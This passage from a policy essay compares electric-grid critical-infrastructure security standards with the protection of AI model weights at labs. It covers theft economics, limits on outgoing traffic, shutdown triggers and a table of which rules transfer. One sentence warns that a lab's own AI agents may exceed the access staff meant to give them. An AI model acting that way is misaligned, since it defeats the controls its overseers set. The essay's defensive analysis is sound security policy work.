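Utilities and labs have many of the same enemies, including foreign intelligence services, disgruntled employees and hackers who get in through suppliers. The early stages of an attack may also look the same. A stolen password can let an intruder into a control centre or a lab, and a second login factor would help at either. These similarities are the strongest reason to expect some CIP standards to work at labs.

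The grid differs from AI labs in what happens after an intruder gets in. To cause a blackout, an attacker has to understand the equipment, operate it and stop the staff from quickly undoing the damage. Customers notice a blackout at once, and after the 2015 attack in Ukraine, power was back within hours. The CIP standards therefore require utilities to have plans for responding to an attack and recovering from it.

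A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and the lab's service may continue uninterrupted. Backups don't help, because the lab still has its own copy. The lab also can't disable a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. Recovery plans therefore matter much less at a lab than on the grid, and preventing and detecting large data transfers matters much more.

Model weights are large enough that a lab can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about four and a half hours. If the lab limited outgoing traffic from its training cluster to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 18.5 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. The lab would also have to stop people from carrying drives out of the building. A traffic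 limit would do little to protect a substation, because the command that opens a circuit breaker is tiny.

Labs can also respond to an alarm by disconnecting a training cluster without putting anyone's electricity at risk, an option utilities often don't have. But FAI points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates the decision, so a regulator might require labs to decide in advance which warning signs would trigger a shutdown.

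Some people doubt that stolen weights will remain so valuable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing power used to train models stays near GPT-4's level while the amount needed to run them grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the training cost but still have to pay to run the model. The cost of training a model of equal ability also falls by about a factor of four each year. A model that cost $400 million to train would cost about $100 million to match a year later and $25 million the year after that, so stealing it would save less each year.

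This argument is good for a thief who wants to sell the model to millions of users, but weaker for an intelligence agency, which may need the model for only a few weeks and can afford to run it. IFP reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within weeks of internal testing. A state that stole such a model could find flaws to exploit before its rivals had matched it.

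Labs must also guard against their own AI agents, which may work inside the networks that hold the model weights and may exceed the access staff meant to give them.

### Which parts of the regime carry over

| Feature of the grid regime | For AI labs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty that covers every important company | Transfers | Thieves can choose the least protected lab |
| A named senior manager responsible for security | Transfers | Someone has to answer for trade-offs between speed and security |
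| Inspectors the company does not choose | Transfers | Self-assessment has failed in other industries |
| Lenient treatment of small, self-reported mistakes | Transfers | Regulators need labs to look for their own faults |
| An information-sharing body separate from enforcement | Transfers | Labs need government intelligence and a safe place to ask for help |
| Prescriptive controls | Needs changing | Training clusters need additions to the ordinary rules |
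| Audits based mainly on documents | Needs changing | Break-in tests give better evidence against state-level attackers |
| Fines | Needs changing | Amounts that worry utilities are small for the largest labs |
| Ratings based on megawatts | Needs changing | The danger of a theft depends on what the model can do |
| Industry ballots on each rule | Does not transfer | Too few companies would vote |
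| Recovery of costs through regulated prices | Does not transfer | Labs compete for customers |
| The 15-minute test for covered computers | Does not transfer | Theft does not have to disrupt anything |

NERC's balloting depends on a large and varied industry. With six labs and a two-thirds threshold, any three could block a rule, and all six would have similar reasons to object to an expensive one. Labs should still comment on drafts, but the regulator would need to write the final text.

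At an AI lab, the 15-minute test would leave out some of the most important computers. On the grid, it sensibly covers systems whose failure or misuse could quickly affect the power supply. But a lab might have an old checkpoint on a forgotten backup server, and nobody would notice for months if that server failed. A thief who copied the checkpoint could still run the model.
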